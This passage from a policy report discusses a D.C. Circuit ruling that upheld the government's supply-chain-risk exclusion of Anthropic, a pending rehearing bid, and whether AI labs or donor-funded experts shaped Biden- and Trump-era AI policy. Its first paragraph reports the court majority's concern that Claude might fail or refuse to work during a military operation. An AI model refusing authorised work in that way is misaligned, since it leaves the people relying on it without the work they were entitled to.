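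Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers manipulation by "any person". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the government's use of this law by two votes to one. The majority thought it was enough that Claude might fail or refuse to work during a military operation, even if Anthropic meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

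That designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government itself kept using a version of Claude after the designation.

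The dispute is evidence against capture of the government under Trump, but it is little evidence either way about Anthropic's influence under Biden. It also involves only one department, and Anthropic signed the White House accord with Trump four days after losing in the appeals court.

### Influence on policy and capture by labs

The network influenced at least two important policies. RAND helped to draft Biden's order, and former CSET staff helped to design the chip controls. Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the work that prepared RAND and the CSET staff for these roles. Whether or not any lab gained, the public can fairly be concerned that a few donors helped to decide which experts were available when the government needed advice. Zwetsloot himself proposes that government offices employ enough technical staff of their own that they no longer need fellowships like his.

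The case for capture by the labs fails for a different reason on each measure. No published evidence shows that a lab asked RAND for the reporting rules in Biden's order. Anthropic lobbied for the chip controls only after they existed. It supported SB 53 before California passed it, but the law puts most of its duties on large companies, including Anthropic. The weakening of Trump's order in 2026 fits the definition of capture best, because company leaders lobbied against binding rules and the president backed away from them. A critic would still have to show that the stricter draft would have served the public better.

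RAND's drafts of the 2023 order would show how much of RAND's wording the White House adopted, and RAND's correspondence with Anthropic and OpenAI from that year could show whether either lab had asked for that wording. In 2024 Cruz demanded a detailed account of RAND's role and the names of everyone who had worked on the order. A congressional committee with subpoena power could also ask for the correspondence.
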